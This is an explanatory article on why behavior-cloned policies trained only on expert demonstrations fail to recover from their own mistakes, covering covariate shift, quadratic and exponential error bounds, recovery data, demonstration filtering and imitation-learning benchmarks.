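# Loss of recovery behavior when cloning only expert demonstrations

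## Why can a clone of a skilled expert not recover from its own mistakes?

Behavior cloning teaches a machine a task by having it copy someone who already does the task well. Engineers use it for self-driving cars, robot arms and game-playing programs, and language models are trained in much the same way when they learn from example answers. The method is simple and often effective, but its best-known weakness comes from the skill of the people it copies. Skilled people rarely get into trouble, so recordings of them contain few examples of getting out of it. A machine trained on these recordings may do well until its first real mistake and then go badly wrong.

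Suppose a driver always keeps to the center of her lane. While she drives, a camera films the road ahead, and a computer stores each image with the steering angle at that moment. She is the expert, meaning the person or program whose actions the machine will copy. An expert is good at the task but need not be perfect. Each recorded drive is a demonstration, a sequence of situations with the actions she took in them. Engineers want to use these demonstrations to produce a policy, a rule that maps what the car observes to its next action. The policy is usually a neural network.

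*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) breaks behavior cloning into four steps: collecting demonstrations, choosing a type of policy, choosing a measure of the gap between the policy's action and the expert's, and adjusting the policy to make that gap as small as possible over all the recordings. This is ordinary supervised learning, the technique also used to train programs to label photographs. It produces a clone without the policy ever having to drive the car.

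After training, the clone drives on its own. One run of a policy acting by itself is a rollout, and the number of steps in the task is the horizon. Driving has long horizons. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a clone that drives a simulated car and makes 20 decisions a second, so one minute of driving has a horizon of 1,200 steps. In training, the clone's answer to one image had no effect on the next, but in a rollout every steering decision moves the car and so changes the next image.

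### Half a meter from the center

Suppose the clone steers slightly too little on a gentle bend. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists several possible causes, including a network too small to reproduce everything the expert does, a limited set of demonstrations, noisy sensors and delays in the controls. The car ends up ten centimeters to the left of center. The expert was sometimes there too, since nobody drives a perfect line, and the clone's next prediction is nearly right. But it steers back a little less firmly than she would have, and the car drifts out to thirty centimeters over the next stretch of road. The recordings hold only a handful of images from that position and none from half a meter out.

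The network outputs a steering angle for any view, but training adjusted its output only for views from near the center of the lane. From half a meter off center, the lane markings appear in a different part of the image. The network may output the angle that suits the most similar view in the recordings, such as a straight road seen from the center, and the car then continues toward the edge. As the car moves farther from the center, the view differs more from the recordings and the next prediction is worse.

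Researchers call this problem covariate shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts. The policy's own actions cause this shift, whereas in many uses of machine learning it comes from outside, as when a hospital replaces the scanner that produced the training images. Each error can make the shift larger. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes the same feedback loop in robots that handle objects. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a study of driving, warns that predictions can degrade rapidly once the car has left the expert's usual situations. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the horizon.

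The clone receives a new image 20 times a second, and the drift is visible in every one, but the clone never learned how to correct it. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* notes that feedback helps a robot respond to deviations but does not ensure that the demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation. The expert in the example could easily steer back from a half-meter drift, but she never had to do so while the camera was running, so that part of her skill is missing from the recordings.

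Engineers have known about this problem since the late 1980s, when it came up with the neural network that Pomerleau built to steer a van (*ALVINN*, 1988). *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), still describes it as a limitation of all variants of behavior cloning. Santana's tutorial and the textbook by Gammelli and colleagues each have a section on it.

Still, it is too strong to say that no such clone can recover, because networks sometimes act sensibly in situations they were never trained on. Kieto's clone may be an example. It was trained on about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot, with no recordings made to show recovery, yet Kieto watched it leave the lane or the road, steer back and resume its route. Kieto describes this as an observation rather than a measurement, since nobody counted how often the car recovered and how often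 it failed to. However, every recording began with the car slightly out of place, by up to a quarter of a meter sideways and three degrees in heading, so the autopilot had small errors to correct at the start. Kieto hypothesizes that the clone extended these small corrections to much larger deviations, helped by inputs that described the road geometry and the path of the lane center. If that is right, the case is less of an exception than it looks, because the training data did contain examples of recovery for the clone to learn from.

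### Why a good test score does not reveal the problem

Developers usually test a trained network by measuring how well it predicts data held out of training. This is a sound test for most applications, but it doesn't show whether a clone can recover from its mistakes, because the held-out recordings also come from the expert driving in the center of the lane. The score measures the clone's accuracy only in situations the expert visits. It would be the same however well or badly the clone steered half a meter to the left.

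Kieto reports that on the held-out 30 percent of each recording, the clone's steering differed from the autopilot's by an average of only 0.013, on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). Kieto does not treat this as evidence that the clone can drive. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of six learning algorithms on eight robot tasks, which also found that low error on held-out demonstrations did not guarantee success at the task.

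The remedy is to run the clone, preferably starting some rollouts from positions in which something has already gone wrong. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *EgoRecovery* with real robots on four tabletop tasks: inserting a brush into a cup, sweeping a table, placing a round disk and stacking cubes. They trained a policy on 50 successful demonstrations per task, then ran it on each task 20 times from the normal starting position and 20 times from a failure position. It completed 37.5 percent of the normal runs and none of the 80 runs from failure positions. Testing only from normal starts would have suggested a mediocre policy without revealing that it had no measurable ability to recover.

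### More recordings of the same kind

The benefit of collecting more data for a weak clone depends on what the new data contain. A second hour of centered driving will help the clone predict better near the center and make fewer mistakes there, but it does not show the clone what to do when the car is half a meter off center.

Ge and colleagues tested a version of this. Adding 300 successful demonstrations per task raised success from normal starts to 45 percent, but success from failure positions stayed at zero. When they instead added 50 demonstrations that began in a failure position and showed how to recover, success from failure positions rose to 52.5 percent. Success from normal starts also rose, to 56.3 percent, presumably because ordinary runs go wrong too.

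The comparison is imperfect. The 300 extra successes came from people using their own hands, whose movements a robot cannot copy directly, whereas the 50 recoveries came from the robot itself. The main experiment did not test adding 50 more robot successes instead, which would have been the fairest comparison. The failure positions in the test also resembled those in the recovery demonstrations, so the result concerns familiar kinds of failure. But these limitations seem unlikely to explain the whole jump from zero to more than half.

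Larger sets of expert data provide similar, though less direct, evidence. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *RaC* that policies trained on more than 5,000 human demonstrations of a single task, hanging a T-shirt on a hanger, succeeded only about 75 percent of the time. They attribute this to the data rather than the learning algorithm, saying that the demonstrations are skewed toward clean successes and contain little data on failure situations. They are arguing for their own data-collection method, and a plateau can have other causes, but their explanation fits the robot results of Ge and colleagues.

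A clone's performance depends on coverage, meaning how much of what the policy will meet in use is represented in its training data. The number of recordings is a poor guide to coverage. Kieto balanced the simulated drives between left turns, right turns and straight roads, but 89 percent of the training examples still showed straight driving, because a car spends most of a 30-second drive approaching a junction or leaving it. An early version of the clone, trained on roughly seven minutes of driving, crashed in about one rollout in ten by Kieto's estimate, and the failures clustered where the data were thin. The later version drove for hours without a collision, on roads with no other traffic. The larger amount of data may not explain the improvement by itself, because Kieto had also changed what went into the recordings by working through the possible starting points and turns one after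 another.

### What filtering takes away

Before training, engineers often filter the demonstrations, removing those they judge to be poor. In the simple form of filtering that Gammelli and colleagues describe, they give each demonstration a total score, rank them and keep only the top few percent. They have good reason to filter, because a clone copies bad habits as readily as good ones.

Suppose that in ten of her hundred recorded drives, the driver glances at a road sign, drifts half a meter and steers back. Any sensible lane-keeping score ranks those ten drives lowest, so the filter discards them. The remaining ninety are smoother on average, but they contain no view of the road from half a meter off center. They also leave the clone with no example of steering back from there, and a stricter filter makes this lack of recovery data worse.

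In *To Err is Robotic* (2024), a study of robot grasping, the team rejected demonstrations with slow grasps or grasping mistakes, and acknowledged that its training data included very few examples of recovering from a mistake. Demonstrations from a good enough expert contain few such examples even without filtering. *PARTNR* (2022), a study of robots that sort blocks into bowls, notes that the expert makes no mistakes, so the demonstrations never include a failure such as a block already lying in the wrong bowl. In *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about driving logs, in which experts rarely come close to breaking a traffic rule.

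The case for filtering is weaker than it sounds because the word "bad" covers mistakes, corrections, and failed attempts. The drift is a mistake, meaning one wrong action or a few in a row. Steering back to the center is the correction. A failed attempt is an entire drive that does not reach its goal, in this case because the car ended up in a ditch. A clone learns to drift by copying the drift and to head for the ditch by copying the end of the failed drive, but it learns to return to the lane by copying the correction. A filter that accepts or rejects whole recordings discards the correction, the only part that teaches recovery, along with the mistake and the failed attempt.

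Real recordings mix mistakes with corrections. In *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN* (2016), a project on robots that assist disabled people, ordinary users demonstrated how to move objects. They missed grasps, bumped the robot's arm into shelves and dropped things. They then tried again or otherwise compensated, and in some cases never finished the task. The researchers trained the robot on all of these demonstrations and report that it learned to correct its own mistakes. Because they did not separate the corrections from the mistakes and failures in training, the result cannot show how much the corrections helped or how much harm, if any, the rest did.

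Hu and colleagues further divide corrections into two kinds. They use "recovery" for returning to an earlier, familiar position and trying again, such as pulling the hanger out of the collar and lifting it clear of the shirt, and "correction" for continuing to the next stage from wherever the error left things. Both are recovery in the ordinary sense, since both get back to a point from which the task can be finished. In a one-percent sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, 3.68 percent of recordings contained at least one recovery in the narrow sense and 16.58 percent contained at least one correction. Human demonstrations therefore include a modest amount of recovery behavior, which a filter that favors clean runs will tend to remove first.

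Gammelli and colleagues also describe finer filtering methods, which weight each action by how much better it is than the average action in the same situation. By that standard, the driver's steering at half a meter scores well even though her drive as a whole scores badly, so training could keep the correction while giving little weight to the drift that led to it. But someone has to estimate how good each action was, and those estimates are likely to be least reliable in the situations that the recordings seldom show.

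## How fast do a clone's mistakes add up?

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the worst-case result mentioned earlier, that a clone's total error can grow with the square of the horizon. Each step of the task has a cost between 0 and 1. In the driving example, a step might cost 0 while the car is in its lane and 1 while it is outside. The clone's error rate, e, is the share of the expert's situations in which the clone would act differently from her. Over a rollout with horizon T, the clone's expected cost is at most T²e higher than the expert's.

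If the expert and the clone drive identical cars from the same starting point, in the same traffic and weather, the cars stay side by side and incur the same cost as long as the clone chooses the same actions as the expert. They separate at the clone's first mistake. The expert's recordings may contain nothing like the situations the clone meets afterwards, so the proof assumes the worst case, in which the clone incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining step and the expert incurs 0.

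Let e₁ be the clone's error rate in the situations the expert is in at step 1, e₂ the rate for step 2, and so on. These T rates average e, so they add up to Te. The cars can have separated by step t only if the clone disagreed with the expert at one of the first t steps. The chance of that is at most e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ, which is never more than Te. The expected extra cost of any single step is therefore at most Te, and the total over T steps is at most T × Te = T²e. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the clone can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can affect.

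The second factor disappears if only the final outcome counts. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) studies tasks that end in either success or failure, and counts an action as a mistake only if even a perfect policy could not succeed after it. In a deterministic task, the probability of failure is at most T times the rate of such mistakes. An early mistake does no more harm than a late one, because either results in the same single failure.

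### Is the bound too pessimistic?

Some tasks reach the quadratic bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates an example by Ross and Bagnell in which the clone's errors all fall on the first step. Its error rate averages e over T steps, so its chance of a mistake at the first step is eT. If it makes that mistake, it incurs a cost of 1 at every step, or T in total. Otherwise it does as well as the expert, whose cost is J. The clone's expected cost is therefore (1 − eT)J + T²e.

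Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that behavior cloning would perform this example's task perfectly after a single demonstration. So the example proves that an error rate of e can lead to a quadratic cost, but not that a clone trained on real demonstrations would make such errors.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove a stronger result. Suppose a task has T steps and S distinct situations, and the learner gets N demonstrations. For any learning method, there is some task on which it falls short of the expert by at least ST²/N, up to a constant factor. This happens because the demonstrations will miss some situations, and the learner has to guess in those. Behavior cloning matches this limit when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, so no other algorithm can do much better in the worst case. A task twice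 as long can therefore require four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee.

### A hundred steps with a 1 percent chance of a slip

Take T = 100, and suppose that a clone has a 1 percent chance of slipping at each step while it is on course. If it never returns after a slip, it is off course at step t whenever it has slipped at least once by then, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of steps off course is the sum of these probabilities:

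(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 100 − 99 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 100 − 99 × 0.634 ≈ 37.

The average hides a wide spread. About 37 percent of rollouts contain no slip at all, and the others lose 59 steps on average.

Now suppose that another clone slips just as often, about once every 100 steps on course, but needs only three steps on average to return. It is then off course for an average of 3 out of every 103 steps, or 2.9 percent of the time.

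The two clones both disagree with the expert in 1 percent of the situations she encounters, so a held-out test would not distinguish them. The table gives the expected number of steps off course for several horizons.

| Horizon | Clone that never returns | Clone that returns in three steps on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 37 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 114 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 29 |

For the clone that recovers, doubling the horizon doubles the time off course. For the clone that doesn't, doubling the horizon at first more than triples that time, but the growth must eventually slow because no clone can spend more than T steps off course. The growth is quadratic only while a rollout without any slip is still likely, up to roughly 1/e steps. Here that is 100 steps, or five seconds of driving for Kieto's simulated car, which makes 20 decisions a second.

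When the slip rate is 1 percent, the bound T²e is 100 steps, the length of the whole task, so it provides no information. The bound is more useful for a better clone. With a slip rate of 0.1 percent, it is 10 steps, and the true figure for a clone that never recovers from a slip is 4.9.

Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence and each prediction depends on the one before. The formula for the expected number of mistakes matches a program that stays wrong after one slip until a second slip happens to cancel it. With 100 steps and a 1 percent slip rate, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, only slightly fewer than if the program never recovered.

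### What a mistake would cost the expert

Some mistakes are harder to undo than others, even for an expert. Ross and colleagues measure this with a number u, which is smaller when a task is more recoverable. Suppose the policy has reached some situation and the expert takes over, either immediately or after any single action, however bad. The expected cost may be higher in the second case, and u is an upper limit on the difference, over all situations the policy might reach and all possible actions.

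*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses essentially the same quantity as u and describes it as the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. On a wide, empty road, u is small because the driver can correct a bad turn of the wheel within a second or two. On a road beside a ditch, one bad turn can ruin the rest of the drive, so u can be as large as T. If the effect of a mistake fades by a fixed proportion at every step, a formula from Ross and colleagues gives a u on the order of 2 when the effect halves each time and 10 when it shrinks by a tenth.

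The size of u also depends on how cost is defined. If the only cost is disagreement with the expert, u is at most 1, because the expert agrees with herself once she takes over. This holds even when the car is in the ditch, so a small u means little unless the cost reflects what people want from the task.

Ross and colleagues prove that a policy's extra cost is at most uTe. In this bound, however, e is the policy's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. The proof uses a chain of drives:

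- In drive 0, the expert takes every action.
- In drive 1, the policy takes the first action and the expert takes the rest.
- In drive 2, the policy takes the first two actions, and so on up to drive T, in which the policy acts throughout.

In both drive t − 1 and drive t, the policy takes the first t − 1 actions, so both arrive at step t in the situations that the policy reaches by itself. The expert then takes over at step t in drive t − 1, and one step later in drive t. If the policy's and expert's actions at step t agree, the two drives have the same cost, and if not, the cost of drive t is at most u higher. On average, then, the cost of drive t is higher by at most u times the policy's error rate at step t of its own rollout. Over all T comparisons, these increases add up to at most u times the sum of those error rates, which is uTe.

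The quantity u describes the task and the expert, because its definition has the expert do the recovering. A small u therefore doesn't show that a clone can recover, which depends on the clone's training. The two clones from the 100-step example have the same u and the same 1 percent error rate on the expert's recordings, but their bounds differ. Suppose the expert, like the clone that recovers, would need three steps to return, so u is 3. The clone that recovers acts wrongly in about 1 percent of the situations it reaches, so its bound is 3 × 100 × 0.01 = 3 steps. The clone that never returns acts wrongly at every step off course, which raises its error rate in its own situations to 37 percent. Its bound is 3 × 100 × 0.37 = 111 steps, more than the task contains.

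Swamy and colleagues use two small example tasks that separate these causes of failure. In CLIFF, the learner can make a single mistake that no amount of skill can undo. In LOOP, the learner can enter a situation that the expert never demonstrated and keep making errors there for the rest of the run. Most remedies for behavior cloning target failures like the one in LOOP. They can do little about CLIFF except make the first mistake less likely.

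Engineers can get a low error rate in the situations the policy reaches by having the expert label those situations, as in the DAgger algorithm. Rajaraman and colleagues found that querying the expert during the task does not improve the worst case. This is compatible with the uTe bound, because the worst case includes tasks in which u is as large as T, which makes the two bounds equally weak.

### When the action is a number

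All these bounds count an action as a mistake unless it matches the expert's exactly. That works for a chess move or a word, but not for a steering angle, because a clone that steers 4.99 degrees when the expert steers 5 has technically made a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that even in a simple problem with one input and one output, where enough examples bring the learner's answers arbitrarily close to the expert's, the expected share of answers that don't match exactly can stay at 100 percent. With e = 1, the quadratic bound is T², which is useless.

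The natural alternative is to measure how far the clone's action is from the expert's. One might then hope that small differences stay small if the system is forgiving. The condition that Simchowitz and colleagues use for a forgiving system is exponential stability. Run two copies of a system from different starting states x₁ and x′₁, with different actions a and a′. The system is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that the gap between the copies always satisfies

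gap after t steps ≤ C ρᵗ |x₁ − x′₁| + C (ρᵗ⁻¹|a₁ − a′₁| + ρᵗ⁻²|a₂ − a′₂| + … + |aₜ − a′ₜ|).

The effect of each difference, whether in the starting state or in an action, is multiplied by ρ at every step. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a constant difference of one unit in the actions never pushes the copies more than 10 units apart.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues call this kind of stability the continuous counterpart of recoverability. An expert who stabilizes the system will eventually recover from any limited disturbance.

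Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of systems in which a clone's error during a rollout can be exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data. This happens even though the systems are stable both when nobody controls them and when the expert does. The expert also always acts the same way in the same state, and her actions change gradually as the state changes. The ratio between the two errors grows at least as fast as 1.05ᵀ, up to constant factors, where T is the number of steps, until the rollout error reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the clone is. The value of 1.05ᵀ is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

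The assumptions don't prevent this because they don't cover the clone. The system is stable when the expert controls it and when nothing does, but the clone is a different controller and can make the system unstable.

### Two systems that look the same in the demonstrations

The core of the proof is a pair of systems, each with its own expert, that a learner can't tell apart. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the expert's demonstrations near the resting point all have x = 0. With one choice of the constants, x changes as follows, where a is the part of the action that acts on x:

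- System A: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y + a
- System B: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y + a

In the demonstrations, x is always zero, so both systems behave identically. Both experts choose a = −0.75y, which keeps x at zero. If x were nonzero, the expert in system A would add −1.5x and the expert in system B would add +0.875x. Each expert's correction would return x to zero in a single step, but the demonstrations contain neither correction.

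A clone that copies the demonstrated behavior also learns to choose −0.75y, and it has to add some response to x, say kx. Near the resting point, every smooth policy is approximately of this form. The rule for x then becomes

- System A: next x = (1.5 + k)x
- System B: next x = (k − 0.875)x

For x to shrink, the number in parentheses must lie between −1 and 1. The two systems' numbers always differ by 2.375, and that interval is only 2 wide, so no k makes x shrink in both. The best compromise is k = −0.3125, which makes the numbers 1.1875 and −1.1875, because any other k makes errors grow faster in one of the systems. With this k, an error in x grows by about 19 percent per step in either system and is 31 times as large after 20 steps.

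Doing nothing would be safe, since both systems are stable by themselves. In system A, x would grow on its own, but it also affects y (by a rule not shown here), and y's effect on x stops the growth. Copying the expert's −0.75y cancels that effect, so nothing stops x from growing. A clone could avoid this by not copying the response to y, but then it would imitate the expert poorly in the demonstrated situations.

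The full construction also includes a way for the clone to reach a nonzero x. Half the runs begin in a separate region, where the expert's first action follows a complicated curve that the clone can learn only approximately. The expert's action brings x exactly to zero, but the clone's action leaves a small error, which then grows.

The result does not depend on how the learner uses the demonstrations. It covers behavior cloning and also methods that are given the cost function, as long as they produce a simple policy without testing it in the system. Longer demonstrations don't help, because x stays at zero in them too. Knowing how the system responds to actions would help, because the learner could then reject every policy that makes the system unstable. Engineers with an accurate model of their robot are therefore in a better position than the theorem suggests.

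### Which policies escape

The clones that can't escape are the ones Simchowitz and colleagues call simple. A simple policy is smooth, it depends only on the current state, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. An ordinary neural network that outputs a single steering angle usually fits this description. Dropping any one of these three restrictions makes the construction fail.

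They illustrate this with a system in which the next x is either ρx + a or −ρx + a. The learner knows ρ, which is greater than 1, but not the sign. Several odd-looking policies keep x under control:

- A policy that alternates between −ρx and +ρx brings x to zero within two steps, because one of the two is the right correction.
- A policy with a memory can observe what its first action did, work out the sign, and act correctly from then on.
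- A policy that picks one of the two corrections at random has a 50 percent chance of reaching zero at each step. After ten steps the chance that x is still nonzero is about one in a thousand, although x is then very large.
- A policy can also choose the correction according to the size of x, switching abruptly at certain thresholds.

Some commonly used policies are not simple. A diffusion policy chooses actions through a random process that can vary by state, and with action chunking a policy commits to several actions at a time. In simulations of the hard stable system, diffusion policies did better than plain cloning, and chunking improved them further. As training went on, plain cloning performed worse in rollouts even as its error on held-out expert data fell. Purely random actions did better in the long run than any of the learned policies because the system's stability kept the effects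 of those actions from building up.

Simchowitz and colleagues built the simulated system to be difficult, so these simulations don't show how often real robots behave like this. Randomness doesn't completely remove the problem either. For a broad class of smooth policies with more flexible noise, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker limit, using a measure that gives extra weight to rare, large errors. The clone's error either grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly with additional data than its error on the expert's situations does.

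### When the system is unstable without the expert

Many systems, such as drones and walking robots, need constant correction to stay stable. For systems that may be unstable on their own but are stable under the expert's control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a much more pessimistic result. Whatever method the learner uses, and even if its policy is complicated, random or non-smooth, there is a system in which the error after T steps grows at least as fast as 2ᵀ, up to constant factors, until it reaches the maximum the cost function allows. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, 20 steps can be enough to turn a tiny error into a serious one.

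The tricks from the previous example fail here because there are too many possibilities to try. With one coordinate and an unknown sign, two guesses are enough, but the proof for unstable systems uses states with many coordinates. The number of coordinates needed rises slowly with the horizon. By the theorem's formula, 43 are enough for a horizon of 100.

It is still a worst-case result, and it does not mean that every clone of a drone pilot will crash. But it rules out a general solution that changes only the learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion: for such systems, the demonstrations themselves have to change. (Letting the learner practice, or ask the expert for corrections, is outside the theorem, which covers only learning from the expert's own runs.)

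### Demonstrations that spread out around the expert's path

The same work by Simchowitz and colleagues also shows that plain behavior cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's states are spread out enough at every step after the first. Roughly, this means they fill a region of the state space in every direction, their density changes gradually across it, and few of them lie close to its edge. The system may be unstable on its own as long as the expert stabilizes it. The expert and the clone must both be smooth, and the clone's error on the expert's data must already be small.

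Under these conditions, the clone's error in a rollout is at most its total error on the expert's data times a multiplier, plus a term for the situations near the edge. The multiplier grows in proportion to the horizon. It also depends on the number of coordinates and on how quickly the expert recovers from disturbances, so it may be large. But doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps only doubles the multiplier, whereas 1.05ᵀ grows 130-fold.

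The two systems show why variation in the demonstrations matters. If a few demonstrations had contained a nonzero x, they would have included the expert's response to it, and the two systems would have looked different. Even an unlimited number of demonstrations with x = 0 would leave k undetermined.

Zhang and colleagues note that, by the standard measures in reinforcement learning theory, expert data have the best possible coverage for imitating the expert, yet the exponential lower bounds still apply. Those measures compare the training data with the situations the expert encounters. A clone also needs examples from just beside the expert's path, so cloning calls for a stricter definition of coverage.

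## When is expert data alone enough, and how can one tell?

The T²e bound describes the worst case, and many clones do far better. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that under fairly ordinary conditions, a clone's shortfall against the expert does not depend on the horizon. This is the strongest argument against treating compounding error as inevitable. The main idea of the proof is to measure the clone's error over whole drives instead of single steps.

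Suppose engineers have a million candidate policies, one of which is exactly the expert's. They record 500 of her drives and pick a candidate that agrees with her at every step of all 500. A candidate that disagrees with her at some step in 3.7 percent of her drives has about a one in 150 million chance of passing. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any policy this bad passes is below 1 percent. So the engineers can be 99 percent sure that their clone disagrees with the expert in fewer than 3.7 percent of her drives.

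The same figure holds for the clone's own drives, because the clone and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree. If each drive counts only as a success or a failure, the clone's success rate is less than 3.7 percentage points below the expert's, whether a drive lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

One factor of T in the T²e bound is there because the errors might be spread out, with one in each drive. But a candidate with errors spread that way would disagree with nearly every recording, so the engineers would have rejected it.

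### The logarithmic loss and its conditions

A neural network rarely fits every recording perfectly, so Foster and colleagues use a measure that doesn't require a perfect fit. It is the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard measure for training language models. The policy gives each possible action a probability, and its penalty at each step is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action. Engineers compute the loss one step at a time, but it measures whole drives, because the penalties in a drive add up to −ln of the probability that the policy would reproduce all of the expert's actions in that drive. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 99 percent at each of 100 steps has only a 37 percent chance of reproducing them all.

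For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the clone's expected reward falls short of hers by at most

8R ln(2M/δ)/N,

where R is the largest possible total reward, M the number of candidate policies, N the number of demonstrations and δ the accepted risk that the bound fails. If training stops slightly short of the best fit, the bound gets only slightly worse. A clone trained simply to minimize the number of mistakes loses this protection, and a small training error can again cost a factor of T.

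T does not appear in the formula, but R and M can depend on it. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall can grow in proportion to T. If the policy also has a separate rule for each step, ln M is proportional to T as well, and the product of the two factors scales with T². This is the setting of the ST²/N limit by Rajaraman and colleagues, so the two results don't conflict. Nearly all practical policies use the same network at every step, which keeps M from growing just because the task is longer.

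The most demanding condition is that the candidate policies include the expert's own. The bound also relies on the clone choosing exactly the expert's action. With continuous actions such as steering angles, the clone can only come close, so the exponential lower bounds for that setting still hold.

The proof shows only that first disagreements with the expert are rare. Like the older proof, it assumes the worst case after one occurs, so a clone can satisfy the bound and still be unable to recover whenever it leaves the expert's path.

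An expert who varies her actions at random is harder to copy. The learner's shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², even when the learner can query the expert.

The theorem also compares the clone with the expert's recorded behavior, including her slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study what it takes to match her intended actions instead. In their model, noise sometimes replaces the action she intended. If this happens at 5 percent of steps, only about one 100-step recording in 170 is free of noise, and only one 200-step recording in 28,500. They prove that any method that learns from recordings alone needs, in the worst case, a number of demonstrations that grows at this exponential rate,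 while a method that can query the noisy expert during its own runs does not. A set of demonstrations large enough to reproduce the expert's recorded behavior can therefore be far too small to learn what she intended.

### Does the horizon stop mattering in practice?

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction by cloning experts in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure earns rewards for walking without falling, and in Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert always averaged 1. For a given number of demonstrations, as the horizon grew, the clone's shortfall stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider. They suspect that longer runs help because each demonstration then contains more examples.

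The result was different in a language task called Dyck, where a small language model receives a sequence of brackets of three types and has to close all the open ones in the right order. The clone's shortfall rose with the number of symbols it had to produce. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because longer sequences require a more complex policy and so a larger set of candidate policies. As evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights grew with the horizon. In a simple car-steering game, that measure grew much less and the shortfall rose only slightly.

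The explanation is reasonable, but the size of a network's weights is a rough proxy for the complexity of what it does. Compounding error would also produce a rising curve, so the Dyck experiment can't show which was responsible. Either way, someone cloning a model for long outputs can't assume that length is harmless.

In these experiments, the clone's network had the same architecture as the expert's but started from new random weights. The shared architecture guarantees that the clone can represent the expert's policy, which the theorem requires but nobody can guarantee when the expert is a person.

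### Were the benchmarks too easy?

Walker2d had already come up in a dispute about whether standard tests show compounding error at all. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) cloned experts on seven common control tasks, using 25 demonstrations for each. On nearly every task, the clone scored within the expert's normal range of variation. In Walker2d it averaged 5,349 against the expert's 5,496, and in HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, it scored slightly higher than the expert. The weakest result was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the clone scored 3,353 against the expert's 4,186, but scores on that task varied widely.

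Other researchers had reported poor results for cloning on some such tasks. When Spencer and colleagues repeated those experiments with better training and different networks, the clones did reasonably well. They concluded that the benchmarks were too easy to reveal the errors that engineers see in real robots, and they sorted imitation problems into three regimes:

- **Easy:** The learner can represent the expert's policy. More data and a sufficiently flexible network solve the problem.
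- **Goldilocks:** The learner cannot represent the expert's policy, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation the learner will reach.
- **Hard:** The learner cannot represent the expert's policy and will reach situations the expert never visits. In the worst case, only repeated access to the expert avoids quadratic growth.

In the Goldilocks regime, the bound on the clone's extra cost is the smaller of T²e and TCue. Here T is the number of steps, e is the error rate, and u is the recoverability number from before. C is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the clone visits a situation to how often the expert does. For a 100-step task with an error rate of 0.1 percent, a u of 3 and a C of 10, the clone's expected extra cost is at most 3 steps, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound.

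Spencer and colleagues propose to reduce this burden with a simulator and the existing recordings. They run the clone in the simulator to see where it goes, then give more weight to recorded examples from places it visits more often than the expert does. If the expert spends 1 percent of her time half a meter off center and the clone spends 10 percent there, the examples from that position count ten times as much. The method works only if the recordings contain such examples, so a clone of the driver who never drifts falls in the Hard regime. Plain cloning left almost no room for improvement on the standard benchmarks, so those tests could not show the method's value.

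They asked for benchmarks with a fixed expert or fixed demonstrations, adjustable difficulty, and a score based on how often the learner disagrees with the expert in the learner's own runs. Later tests have met some of these criteria. Robomimic, the six-algorithm comparison mentioned earlier, includes recordings by human operators, who vary in style and make errors. Held-out error was an unreliable guide there, but according to Gao and colleagues, learning from human demonstrations also solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison could not. Harder benchmarks have shown the weakness of cloning, but also that it can still work well. The tests by Ge and colleagues that began in failure positions went further by measuring recovery directly.

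### A learner that cannot match its expert

A learner may be unable to match the expert because its network is too small, its body differs from the expert's, or it lacks information the expert has. Minimizing the logarithmic loss can then produce the wrong policy even with unlimited data.

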